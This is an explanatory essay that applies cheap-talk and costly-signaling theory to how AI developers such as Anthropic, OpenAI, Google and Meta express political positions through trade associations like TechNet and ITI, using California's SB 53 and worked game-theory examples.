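# Costly signals and cheap talk in corporate political dissent

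## How companies take political positions through trade associations

A trade association lobbies governments on behalf of the companies whose dues fund it. Members often disagree about a particular bill, and occasionally one says publicly that its association is wrong. Observers then have to decide how much weight to give the statement, because a company can have reasons to announce a view that it holds only weakly or not at all. Economists study this kind of problem as signaling, which concerns what an observer can learn from the actions of someone who might want to mislead. The problem comes up often in AI policy because the few companies that build the most capable models belong to many of the same associations and disagree about regulation.

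SB 53, a California bill from 2025, requires the developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious safety incidents to the state and to publish a report with each new model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, lists Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among the bill's supporters. It lists TechNet, a technology trade association, under "oppose unless amended". TechNet had announced Anthropic as a new member at least eleven months earlier.

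Anthropic wrote to the legislature that SB 53 would legally require practices that it and other developers already followed, and that without such a law competition could push them to cut back on safety. TechNet and two other associations jointly wrote that the law should apply based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, that a fine of up to $1 million was too steep for a paperwork error, and that companies should get at least 60 days to fix a violation. TechNet's announcement does not establish whether Anthropic was still paying dues at the time, but if it was, its money helped pay for lobbying against a bill that Anthropic endorsed.

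A legislator cannot tell from Anthropic's endorsement letter and its TechNet dues whether the company wanted the bill. Anthropic may have wanted it while TechNet spoke for its other members, or it may have wanted credit for the endorsement while expecting TechNet to get the bill weakened. It would have sent the same letter and paid the same dues in either case.

The views of companies that kept quiet are even harder to determine. Anthropic is the only major AI developer in the committee's list of supporters and opponents. But Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, its 2025 list of the politically active groups it funds, includes seven of the nine organisations that opposed the bill outright or unless amended. Meta's list for the same year includes six. Either company may have agreed with the associations, or not cared much, or argued for the bill in private and lost.

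### What dues pay for

The trade association TechNet says in *Benefits of Membership* that its state team worked on 808 bills in 2025 and that, by its own count, its position prevailed 87 percent of the time. Members get a weekly report on legislation, a monthly meeting on federal policy, and lobbying days in state capitals. In March 2026 TechNet took its members' executives to Washington, where they met nearly 40 members of Congress. It also runs political action committees (PACs), which collect donations to support candidates. Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) says that growing companies join because they want support and help fighting off bills they dislike.

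The Information Technology Industry Council, or ITI, offers companies a similar service in Washington. It represents 80 companies, according to the *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026), which one of its senior vice presidents gave to the Senate Banking Committee. One of ITI's aims is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2026 ITI's nonprofit arm flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives from Google, Nvidia and other companies, as Shaw reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026). Four days after the aides returned, two members of the House released a 269-page draft bill that would require large AI developers to undergo safety audits twice a year and bar states from passing new AI rules for three years. ITI praised the draft, but it was presumably well under way before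 the trip, so the trip is better evidence that ITI has access to congressional staff than that it influenced the bill.

Associations also defend members in trouble. In early 2026 the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. ITI wrote a letter of concern that did not name the company, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). TechNet, ITI and two other associations later filed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit over the designation. Dues pay for this kind of help as well as for lobbying, so a company can have good reasons to keep paying them even when it thinks its association is wrong about one bill.

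Companies often keep their trade association dues secret. Microsoft discloses ranges. In its 2024 fiscal year it paid ITI between $100,000 and $499,000, of which $81,375 was not tax-deductible. US law does not let companies deduct lobbying costs, so that figure is roughly the part of the dues that ITI spent on lobbying. That part is between 16 and 81 percent of the total, a range too wide to be very informative. Microsoft paid the US Chamber of Commerce more, between $500,000 and $999,999, of which $283,500 was not deductible.

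### How an association arrives at a position

Members rarely want exactly the same thing, and they do not all try equally hard to get it. A simple way to picture the result is as an average of what members want, weighted by the effort each one puts in:

P = (e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + … + eₙpₙ) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

Suppose a trade association's position is the average of what its members want, weighted by each member's effort, meaning staff time on policy committees, dues, and calls to the association's president. On a scale where 0 means "kill the bill" and 10 means "pass it as written", Company A wants 10 and puts in one unit of effort. Companies B and C each want 2 and put in three units each. Company D wants 5 and puts in one. The association's position is 27/8, or about 3.4, compared with an unweighted average of about 4.8. If A triples its effort, the position rises to 4.7. If A quits in protest,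 it falls to 2.4. So a member that leaves over a bill may make the association's lobbying on that bill worse from its own point of view.

Companies tend to put more effort into a trade association's position when they have more money at stake. One that expects a bill to cost it a lot will send people to every meeting, while one that expects a small benefit probably won't. Participation also varies with company size. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that most members have little reason to pay for lobbying, since they benefit from a favourable law whether or not they paid, and that associations therefore attract them with services that only members get. This describes small companies fairly well, but big ones are more likely to join for the politics and to help set the position.

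The formula leaves out some rules that real associations have. Some associations say they act by consensus, but at ITI, consensus evidently did not mean that every member agreed. An ITI spokesperson told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that opposition to three bills on chip exports was the "broad consensus position" of the membership, yet Anthropic supported all three and quit ITI over them.

The founder of Chamber of Progress, a centre-left technology group, told Axios that its corporate partners pay but do not vote on policy or sit on the board (*Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition*, 2021). According to the group's profile in the National Law Review, *Chamber of Progress*, partners also have no veto. They can still stop paying, and the staff must know which positions would make them do so. The partners therefore probably have some influence on the group's positions, though less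 directly than at an association where members vote.

Outsiders see the position a trade association takes, but not what each member wanted or how hard it pushed. Many combinations of member preferences and pressure could produce the same position. Attributability is the extent to which an outsider can trace a lobbying position back to a particular company. It is usually low for association lobbying, so an association is useful cover for a company whose position would be unpopular.

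### What a member can do when it disagrees

A company's stated position is what it publicly says it wants from policy. Dissent here means an act that outsiders can trace to a member company and that goes against a position its association or most of its industry takes. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework and the SANDBOX Act* includes Meta and Microsoft under their own names. Their support for Senator Ted Cruz's AI framework was not dissent, because the trade associations ITI and TechNet are on the same list.

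The easiest option for an unhappy member is to do nothing and let the association speak for it. Companies try to limit what people infer from their membership. Google's *Transparency* page says that supporting a group does not mean endorsing its whole agenda, and Meta says much the same. These disclaimers cover every position at once, so they don't help a legislator learn where a company stands on a particular bill. Microsoft's *Guiding Participation in Public Policy Process US* goes a little further, saying the company will not support groups that spend heavily on working against its direct business interests and policy agenda. If Microsoft follows that rule, its membership of an association implies that it finds the lobbying acceptable on the whole.

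A member can also argue inside the association. This may well change more than a public letter would, because it directly affects the position that lobbyists take to the legislature. But outsiders cannot see it, so it does not count as dissent and the company gets no credit for it. A company that only claims to have argued gets unearned credit.

A company can also dissent publicly by endorsing a bill or testifying for it on its own, withholding its dues, or leaving the association. Google reserves the right to stop paying any association that uses its money for political expenditures, and Microsoft's *Public policy engagement* page rules out the use of its funds for election advertising. Neither condition appears to stop an association from using the money to lobby legislators. A company can combine these options, or speak against the association while remaining a dues-paying member, as Anthropic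 seems to have done with TechNet over SB 53.

Last, a company can fund the other side's campaign. In the United States, it often does this through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The best-known one in AI policy, Leading the Future, campaigns on the industry's side. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes it as an effort against tougher AI laws and the lawmakers behind them. It can be hard to tell whose position a donation expresses. OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it has given nothing to any super PAC and that its president, Greg Brockman, supports Leading the Future in a personal capacity.

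### Who is watching

Legislators, the main audience, want to know whether a company will still back a bill once the amendments start and whether the industry's warnings about cost are true. When a company that would have to comply says it can, its statement is useful evidence against those warnings.

Customers mostly want to know whether they approve of the company. Few of them read committee analyses, so they rely on journalists and campaign groups to interpret them. Employees want to know whether the lobbying matches the mission they joined for, and skilled AI researchers can go to a competitor if it doesn't. Investors want to know whether a rule would hurt the company more than others. Rival firms have a narrower interest in whether the industry will stay united against the bill and whether the dissenter expects to gain from a rule that costs them more.

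A public letter reaches all of these people at once. A company might write one mainly to impress the engineers it hopes to hire, and a legislator who reads it cannot easily tell that this was the motive.

### The developers and the associations they belong to

Six companies come up repeatedly below. Anthropic makes Claude and describes itself as a safety and research company. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Google makes the Gemini models, and Microsoft sells AI through its cloud and office software. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and develops its own models. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok.

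Four associations also recur. ITI and TechNet lobby in Washington, and TechNet has a large operation in the states. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) dates from 1972 and also goes to court against laws it considers unconstitutional or harmful to innovation. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* page lists people from Google, Amazon and Apple. Chamber of Progress began in 2021 under Adam Kovacevich, a former head of policy at Google.

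The table shows what companies, associations and news reports have disclosed about memberships, with the date of each record. The TechNet dates for Anthropic and OpenAI are the latest they could have joined, because TechNet's *Member Announcements* page, which runs from newest to oldest, lists both companies below Cohere, whose arrival Axios reported on October 1, 2024.

| Developer | ITI | TechNet | CCIA | Chamber of Progress | Source |
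|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Left, September 2026 | Joined by October 2024; current status unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Axios; TechNet |
| OpenAI | Member, September 2026 | Joined by October 2024; current status unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Axios; TechNet |
| Google | Member, September 2026 | On 2025 list | On 2025 list | On 2025 list | Axios; Google |
| Microsoft | On fiscal 2024 list | Not on fiscal 2024 list | Not on fiscal 2024 list | Not on fiscal 2024 list | Microsoft |
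| Meta | On 2025 list | On 2025 list | On 2025 list | Not on 2025 list | Meta |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |

An association's absence from a company's list is weak evidence that the company isn't a member. Microsoft's list only covers memberships of $25,000 or more, and the newest edition on its website is from 2024. Meta calls its list "representative", so it may be incomplete. Meta, then called Facebook, was one of the companies that backed Chamber of Progress at its launch. OpenAI also belongs to BSA, a software industry association that isn't in the table and that announced OpenAI as a member in July 2024 (BSA, 2024). A "Business Software Association", which is probably the same group, opposed SB 53.

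Companies disclose less about the dues they pay. Google and Meta name their trade associations but don't give the amounts. In its 2026 statement on political advocacy, OpenAI asks the public to judge it by what it says and does openly. The statement doesn't mention its trade associations or what it pays them.

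## Cheap talk: when free statements carry information

A company can announce that it supports the goals of a bill without spending anything, and outsiders can't verify whether it does. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, define it as talk that is not verifiable, not binding and not directly costly. A company can still gain or lose a lot indirectly, through how people respond to what it says.

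Cheap talk includes both honest statements and lies (statements the speaker believes to be false), because both are free to make. It can also be precise. A company can say "The maximum fine should be $400,000," but no one can check whether it really wants that figure.

Claims that listeners can check belong to a different branch of the theory. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes models of "verifiable disclosure", in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. If a company says it publishes a safety report with every model, a legislator's aide can look for the reports. If the company could easily show the reports and doesn't, the aide will probably suspect that they don't exist, so silence is also informative in these models.

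A single letter can include some claims that outsiders can check and others that they can't. For example, outsiders could at least partly check Anthropic's statement that it already followed the practices in SB 53, but not whether it really wanted the bill.

### Why anyone would believe a free statement

Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that cheap talk can be informative even though a liar can produce it as easily as anyone else. The listener acts on what they hear, and if a misinformed listener would do something the speaker dislikes, the speaker has a reason to be honest.

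Their example is a firm that has to give a worker, Sally, one of two jobs. The demanding job suits someone of high ability, and the other someone of low ability. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she will tell the firm the truth about her ability, and the firm can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the firm will learn nothing by asking.

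An AI developer that tells a legislator which of two safety tests works better is in Sally's first situation, if it must run one of them and both cost the same. A developer that tells a legislator how much it cares about safety is in Sally's second situation, because it wants to be believed whether or not it is telling the truth.

### Crawford and Sobel's model

Most lobbying falls between these extremes, because the company and the legislator want some of the same things. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled this with a sender who knows something relevant to a decision the receiver must make. The two prefer different actions, and both know the size of the difference, called the bias. Crawford and Sobel found that the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that the receiver learns more when their preferences are closer. Kono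 and Kandori (2021) later corrected mistakes in part of the proof, but the theorem still holds.

Suppose a rule can have any strictness from 0 to 1. The right strictness, s, depends on how dangerous AI models are, which the company knows. The legislator knows only that every value of s is equally likely. The legislator wants to set the rule, y, equal to s, while the company wants it 0.1 laxer. Each loses the square of the distance between the rule and its own ideal:

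Legislator's loss = (y − s)²

Company's loss = (y − (s − 0.1))²

If the legislator believed exact numbers, a company that knew the right strictness was 0.5 would say 0.4. A legislator who expected this would add 0.1 to the company's number, so the company would say 0.3 and the legislator would again arrive at 0.4. Exact numbers are fully credible only when the bias is zero.

Vaguer messages can work. Suppose the company says either "mild" or "serious", and the legislator takes these to mean that s is below or above some cutoff, t. The legislator's best response is the middle of the range, which is t/2 after "mild" and (1 + t)/2 after "serious". For the company to use the words in the way the legislator understands them, it must be indifferent between the two responses when s is exactly t. Its ideal rule at that point, t − 0.1, therefore has to lie halfway between them:

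t − 0.1 = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2]

This gives t = 0.7, so the legislator sets the rule at 0.35 after "mild" and 0.85 after "serious". A company at 0.7 wants 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both. At 0.65 it wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so it says "mild". At 0.8 it wants 0.7, which is closer to 0.85, so it says "serious" even though it will get a stricter rule than it wants. It would like to understate the danger slightly, but saying "mild" would understate it too much.

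This bias is too large for a third message. For the company to be indifferent at every cutoff, each range has to be narrower than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Three ranges would have to be 0.73, 0.33 and −0.07 wide, but a width cannot be negative. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) shows that, in general, j messages require a bias below 1/(2j(j − 1)), which is 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four.

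With two messages, the cutoff is 0.5 plus twice the bias. At a bias of 0.25 it reaches 1, which leaves no range for "serious". The company would say "mild" however dangerous the models were, so the legislator would ignore the message and set the rule at 0.5.

The table applies the same method to other biases. Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992) computed cutoffs for a sender who wants more than the receiver does, in a software paper also called *Strategic Information Transmission*. The table's cutoffs for a bias of 0.05 are the mirror image of theirs.

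| Bias | Most messages possible | Cutoffs | Legislator's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | None | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 and 0.87 | 0.103 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.145 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.205 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.250 |

The company also suffers from its lack of credibility. With a bias of 0.1 and two messages, its average loss is about 0.041. If the legislator always learned the truth, the company's loss would be only 0.010, even though it would never get exactly the rule it wanted. It would do better if it could commit in advance to being honest, but once it knows the truth, it is tempted to distort it slightly.

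Repeated dealings can encourage honesty. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) examines a sender and receiver who meet repeatedly, and finds that the receiver can reward honesty with a compromise closer to the receiver's ideal than to the sender's. Lobbyists often deal with the same committee for years, so this model may be more realistic than one of a single conversation. Their talk is then not entirely cheap, because a lobbyist caught lying loses future compromises.

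### Babbling

Cheap talk can fail to convey information even when the bias is small. If the legislator ignores everything the company says, the company has no reason to make its statements informative, and the legislator is then right to ignore them. Neither can do better by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and one exists in every cheap-talk game.

The model cannot rule out babbling because words have no fixed meaning in it. Dean (2017), in lecture slides also called *Cheap Talk*, says that the names of football teams would work as well as any other messages. Farrell and Rabin argue that people who share a language instead start from the usual meaning of what they hear, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

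Experiments support Farrell and Rabin to some extent. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports that senders in the laboratory revealed more, and receivers relied more on what they heard, than the theory allows. Lobbyists may not be as candid, because their job is to persuade.

### One speaker, two audiences

A company that makes a public statement about a bill is talking to both customers and legislators, and may want the two audiences to believe different things. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, the truth takes one of two values, each audience chooses between two actions, and the speaker cares about the total it gets from both audiences.

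Suppose a safety bill could be either cheap or expensive for a company to comply with. The company wants legislators to think compliance would be expensive, so that they weaken the bill. It wants customers to think compliance would be cheap, because that suggests the company already takes the precautions. The table gives made-up values for what the company gains if an audience believes the truth instead of the opposite.

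| Truth | Legislators | Customers | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance is cheap | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Compliance is expensive | +3 | −2 | +1 |

In private, the company will tell legislators that the bill is expensive and customers that it is cheap, whatever the truth, so neither audience learns anything. If the company has to tell both audiences the same thing, honesty gains it 1 whether the bill is expensive or cheap, so both can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that wants bond-raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it isn't.

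A second audience can also make a speaker who would be honest in private uninformative in public. Suppose a company knows its safety testing is inadequate and would admit this to legislators in confidence, because it wants a law that makes every developer test more. It gains 1 from being honest with legislators but would lose 3 if customers heard the same admission. In public it will say that its testing is fine, as it would if that were true, so legislators learn nothing from a public hearing. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. If the company would lose only 0.5 with customers, it would make the admission publicly, and customers would learn something they could not have learned from talking to the company privately.

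A public statement is not necessarily more credible than a private one. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a speaker who would be honest with each audience separately would also be honest with both at once, but this doesn't hold generally. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, extended the model to three types of speaker and found cases in which information flows in private but no public statement is credible. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) adds witnesses to Crawford and Sobel's model. In its worked example, witnesses raise a bias of δ to δ + δ², so a bias of 0.08, which allows three messages, becomes 0.0864, which allows only two.

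In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested the two-audience idea in a laboratory and found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes communication between a sender and the first. It is uncertain how far this applies to companies, but they at least face the conflicting temptations that the theory requires.

Companies can also say nothing. If legislators already assume that compliance is expensive and customers already assume it is cheap, silence is worth 3 to the company in the example above, and honesty only 1. A trade association makes silence easier, because it can tell legislators that a bill is too expensive while the member company tells customers that it takes safety seriously.

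### Applying the theory to corporate statements

Almost any AI company could publish the sentence "We support sensible federal regulation", because "sensible" can describe strict safety rules or a single reporting form. If the sentence rules out only the bottom 5 percent of a strictness scale from 0 to 1, a legislator's best guess of the company's position should rise from 0.5 to 0.525. The most informative word is probably "federal", because a company that hopes Congress will override state laws has a particular reason to include it. Even "federal" is weak evidence, since a company can want both federal and state rules.

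Politicians make similar statements. *Strategic Symbolic Politics* (Foster 2020) examines public acts that are costless and have no consequences of their own, such as campaign statements and the cosponsorship of bills. Politicians may use these acts to show a group that they share its preferences, but Foster observes that the acts' credibility seems doubtful at first, because a politician who doesn't share those preferences has much the same reason to perform them.

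Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more attention, so a legislator should usually take it seriously when a company that wants lax rules says that strict ones are necessary. In the example with a bias of 0.1, the company wants a laxer rule, so "serious" is the message against its interest. That message narrows the truth to a range 0.3 wide, while "mild" leaves a range of 0.7. The legislator's average error is 0.075 after "serious" and 0.175 after "mild".

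This works only if the legislator is right about what the company wants. Suppose the company secretly wants a rule 0.1 stricter than the right one, perhaps because the rule would hurt its rivals more. The legislator still thinks it wants a laxer rule and responds with 0.35 or 0.85 as before. The company will now say "serious" whenever the right strictness is above 0.5. In those cases the right strictness averages 0.75, but the legislator sets the rule at 0.85, which is the average strictness the company wanted.

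Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 may be less of a statement against interest than it looks. The bill regulates companies like Anthropic, but Anthropic said it already followed most of the practices involved. If so, complying would cost it relatively little. That makes it easier to believe that Anthropic wanted the bill, but also means Anthropic gave up less by supporting it than a company that had to change more would have.

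A specific forecast is harder to classify. "Complying will take us four employees and $2 million a year" is cheap talk when a company says it, because nobody can check it yet. But the company risks losing credibility if someone later compares the forecast with what happened. "Compliance will be burdensome" carries almost no such risk, because hardly any outcome would clearly contradict it.

Forecasts that help to kill a bill are also safer to exaggerate than forecasts that help to pass one, because people can test a forecast about a bill's effects only if the bill passes. If a company warns that a bill will drive AI developers out of the state and legislators drop the bill, no one finds out whether the developers would have left. But if the company says it can comply easily and the bill passes, everyone can see whether it does.

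A legislator can learn more from a supportive company by asking which amendments would make it withdraw its support. The answer is still free to give, but the legislator may be able to check it within weeks, when the amendments arrive.

Cheap talk is most useful to legislators on practical questions, such as whether a reporting deadline is workable, when they know roughly what the company wants and want something similar themselves. It can also inform them when the company would lose more with another audience by lying than it would gain with legislators. It is much less useful for finding out whether a company wants a bill, because a company that only wants credit for supporting the bill will also say it wants it, unless saying so would hurt the company more than the credit would help.

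## Costly signals: what makes a cost informative

A company that really wants a bill to pass can try to prove it by doing something expensive. The expense alone proves little, because a company that only wants credit for supporting the bill may be willing to pay it too. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out when a cost is informative, using the example of an employer who can see applicants' education but not their productivity.

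In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones only y/2, in money and effort. The education doesn't make anyone better at the job. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else. If that level is 1.5, reaching it raises a worker's pay by 1, so the more productive workers will do it at a cost of 0.75, but the less productive workers won't at a cost of 1.5. The employer can then tell the two groups apart, and the same holds for any level between 1 and 2.

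Spence's condition is that a signal must cost less for people who have the quality it is supposed to show. If education cost everyone the same, all workers would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

Signaling can leave everyone worse off. If a quarter of the workers are less productive and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.75. If workers can signal and the required education level is 1.5, the more productive workers keep 1.25 after paying for their education, and the others get 1. A sincere company would likewise rather be believed without having to send a costly signal.

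Spence also points out that people who get an education need not think of themselves as signaling. Similarly, a company may do something costly for ordinary business reasons and reveal what it wants by accident.

### An example in dollars

Suppose two companies say they support a bill. The sincere one would gain $200 million if it passed. The opportunist would lose $200 million, and supports the bill only for the credit. Being believed is worth $15 million to either company, in goodwill from customers, employees and legislators. Either could also run a campaign that raises the bill's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, which is worth $10 million to the sincere company and costs the opportunist $10 million. The most that each would pay for the campaign is therefore:

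Sincere company: $15m + (5% × $200m) = $25m

Opportunist: $15m − (5% × $200m) = $5m

If a free statement had the same effects as a $20 million campaign, both companies would make it. The opportunist would come out $5 million ahead, even after helping a bill it dislikes. This outcome is called pooling, because the companies act alike and legislators can't tell them apart. When the companies have to spend $20 million on the campaign, the outcome is separating. Only the sincere company runs it, because it comes out $5 million ahead, while the opportunist would lose $15 million.

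The campaign satisfies Spence's rule even though its price is the same for both companies, because the opportunist also loses by helping the bill, which makes the campaign's total cost higher for it. If the campaign had no effect on the bill, both companies would pay up to $15 million for it, and no price would distinguish them. Advertisements about a company's concern for safety have this problem however much the company spends on them.

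The price that separates the companies also depends on how much they gain from being believed. If being believed is worth $35 million, the opportunist will pay up to $25 million and the sincere company up to $45 million, so both will now run the $20 million campaign.

Legislators rarely know these figures, so they should usually treat a costly act as evidence rather than proof. Suppose half of the companies that support a bill are sincere. Being believed is worth $15 million to 70 percent of companies and $35 million to the other 30 percent. Out of 100 companies, all 50 sincere ones would run the $20 million campaign, along with 15 of the 50 opportunists. A legislator who sees the campaign should therefore raise the chance that the company is sincere from 50 percent to about 77 percent. (This ignores the fact that being half believed is worth less than being fully believed.)

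A company that doesn't run the campaign may still be sincere. If it would gain only $50 million from the bill, it would pay at most $17.5 million for the campaign, so it wouldn't run it. Observers also can't tell from the campaign why a company wants the bill. A company that expects the bill to hurt its rivals may pay as much as one that worries about safety.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

Political scientists have used the same idea to study threats between countries. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to show they are serious. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next, or they can tie their hands, for example by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying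 their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon acknowledged that this logic seems plausible but doesn't hold in every real case.

Tied hands appeal to a sincere company because they cost it nothing as long as it keeps its word. Suppose a company promises to back the bill until the final vote and would lose $20 million in goodwill by breaking the promise. Keeping it raises the bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, which costs the opportunist $20 million. Being believed is again worth $15 million, and the company gets that credit as soon as it makes the promise. The opportunist would end up $5 million behind whether it kept the promise or broke it, so only the sincere company will make it.

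If keeping the promise raised the bill's chance of passing by only 5 points, the opportunist would gain $5 million by making and keeping the promise. The legislator couldn't tell whether the company wanted the bill, but could still rely on its support. Being able to rely on that support may be more useful to someone counting votes than knowing the company's real preference.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argued that Fearon's list was incomplete. The sender incurs sunk costs now, whatever it does later, and tied-hands costs later, but only if it goes back on its word. Quek added the two missing combinations: installment costs, which the sender incurs later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs now but can offset by following through.

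| | The cost falls whatever the company does later | The cost depends on what the company does later |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk: it buys advertisements for a bill | Reducible: it hires its own lobbyists, then threatens to leave its association. It needs them if it leaves, but has paid for them unnecessarily if it stays |
| Paid later | Installment: it signs a binding five-year contract to fund a group that campaigns for regulation | Tied hands: it promises publicly to back a bill and will lose goodwill if it reverses |

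Most real signals combine several of these costs. When a country builds a nuclear base abroad to show it will defend an ally, Quek counts the construction as a sunk cost and the upkeep as an installment cost. Installments can be less reliable than they look, because the sender may stop paying. If a company announces five years of funding without signing a contract, for example, most of that funding is only a promise.

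### Which costs people find convincing

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017, using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one kind of cost and one of three amounts (0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly"). They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

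| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs each made a threat more credible than one with no cost. High installment costs also raised credibility, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.147). Low costs raised credibility only when they were reducible. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, the average rating was slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at 0, though none of these differences was statistically significant. This is perhaps because people take a small payment as a sign that the sender wasn't willing to make a large one. If so, a company that gives a token sum to a campaign may gain no credibility from it.

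Comparing the four kinds of cost is risky. A threat that cost nothing was rated 3.11 in one experiment and 4.45 in another, so the wording seems to have moved the ratings by more than most of the high costs did. The participants were also judging imaginary countries, and it is unclear whether legislators judge companies the same way.

The experiments measured what people believe, which can differ from what they should believe. In games Quek ran for an earlier 2016 study, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, so sinking costs gave opponents information about a player's resolve. But opponents were no more likely to back down when a player sank costs.

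### Models of costly lobbying

Lobbying itself costs money, so a policymaker can learn something from a group's decision to lobby. Potters and van Winden modelled this in 1992. Suppose an interest group wants an exemption from a rule. The exemption is worth $3 million to the group if the rule is hard to comply with and $1 million if it is easy. The policymaker wants to grant the exemption only if compliance is hard. If lobbying costs $2 million, only a group that finds compliance hard will lobby, so the policymaker can believe it. If lobbying cost $500,000, either kind of group would lobby, and if it cost $4 million, neither would.

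Silence is harder to interpret. Suppose the policymaker starts out 70 percent sure that compliance is hard, which is enough to grant the exemption. If the policymaker infers nothing from silence, both kinds of group can save their money and get the exemption anyway. Weinreb and Ricart-Huguet (2014), in *A correction to Potters and van Winden (1992)*, proved that there is also an outcome the original paper had missed, in which groups that find compliance hard lobby only some of the time. In this example, they would lobby four times out of seven, and the policymaker would grant the exemption to a third of the groups that stayed quiet. Lobbying would then prove that compliance was hard, while silence would leave the policymaker thinking it equally likely to be hard or easy.

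Spending can also make a company's claims more precise. In *Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1998) extended Crawford and Sobel's model by letting the sender publicly destroy money as well as talk. Kartik (2005), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found an error in their main theorem but confirmed that a sender can reveal exactly what it knows by burning money.

In the earlier example, a company that wanted a rule 0.1 laxer than the right strictness could credibly say only "mild" or "serious". Suppose instead that the legislator believes any number the company claims, provided that the company burns 0.2 × (1 − the claimed number), in the same units as its losses. Claiming 0.5 then costs 0.10 and claiming 0.4 costs 0.12. If the right strictness is 0.5, the laxer rule is worth only 0.01 to the company, so it won't pay the extra 0.02 to claim 0.4. If the right strictness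 is 0.4, the laxer rule is worth 0.03, so it will. The extra payment is informative because the laxer rule is worth more to the company when the claim of 0.4 is true.

The legislator now learns everything, but the company burns 0.1 on average, which brings its average loss to 0.11. That is worse than its loss of about 0.041 with two free messages, and worse than the loss of about 0.093 it would have if the legislator ignored it completely. The company pays anyway because a legislator who expects the payment will assume the worst about a company that doesn't make it. Companies may therefore prefer that nobody expects proof from them.

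Kartik also showed that if the company can burn only a little money, the result is close to that of ordinary cheap talk. Like Quek's experiments, this is a reason to doubt that token spending helps much.

Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, argued that companies spend on politics partly to show regulators that they are willing to fight. Their model predicts that big political spenders comply less with the rules than smaller ones but face less monitoring. It also predicts that companies with publicly visible problems cut their political spending. They tested both predictions using the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections of 63 privately operated nuclear plants and the political spending of the plants' parent companies, and found strong evidence for the first and qualified support for the second.

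The first result could have other explanations. For example, the companies' donations may have won them friends in Congress who pressured the regulator. Still, the study suggests that a costly act can be credible without showing what the company says it shows. Heavy election spending shows that a company cares who wins, but regulators may conclude mainly that the company could make trouble for them if they act against it.

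### "Decoding Intentions" and the dispute at OpenAI

In October 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the four mechanisms to AI in a report called *Decoding Intentions*. The report used public commitments to test AI models as an example of tied hands, large investments in testing facilities as an example of sunk costs, long-term verification of AI systems as an example of installment costs, and investment in more interpretable models as an example of reducible costs.

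The report defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands well but doesn't really fit sunk costs, which the sender incurs whether or not it backs down.

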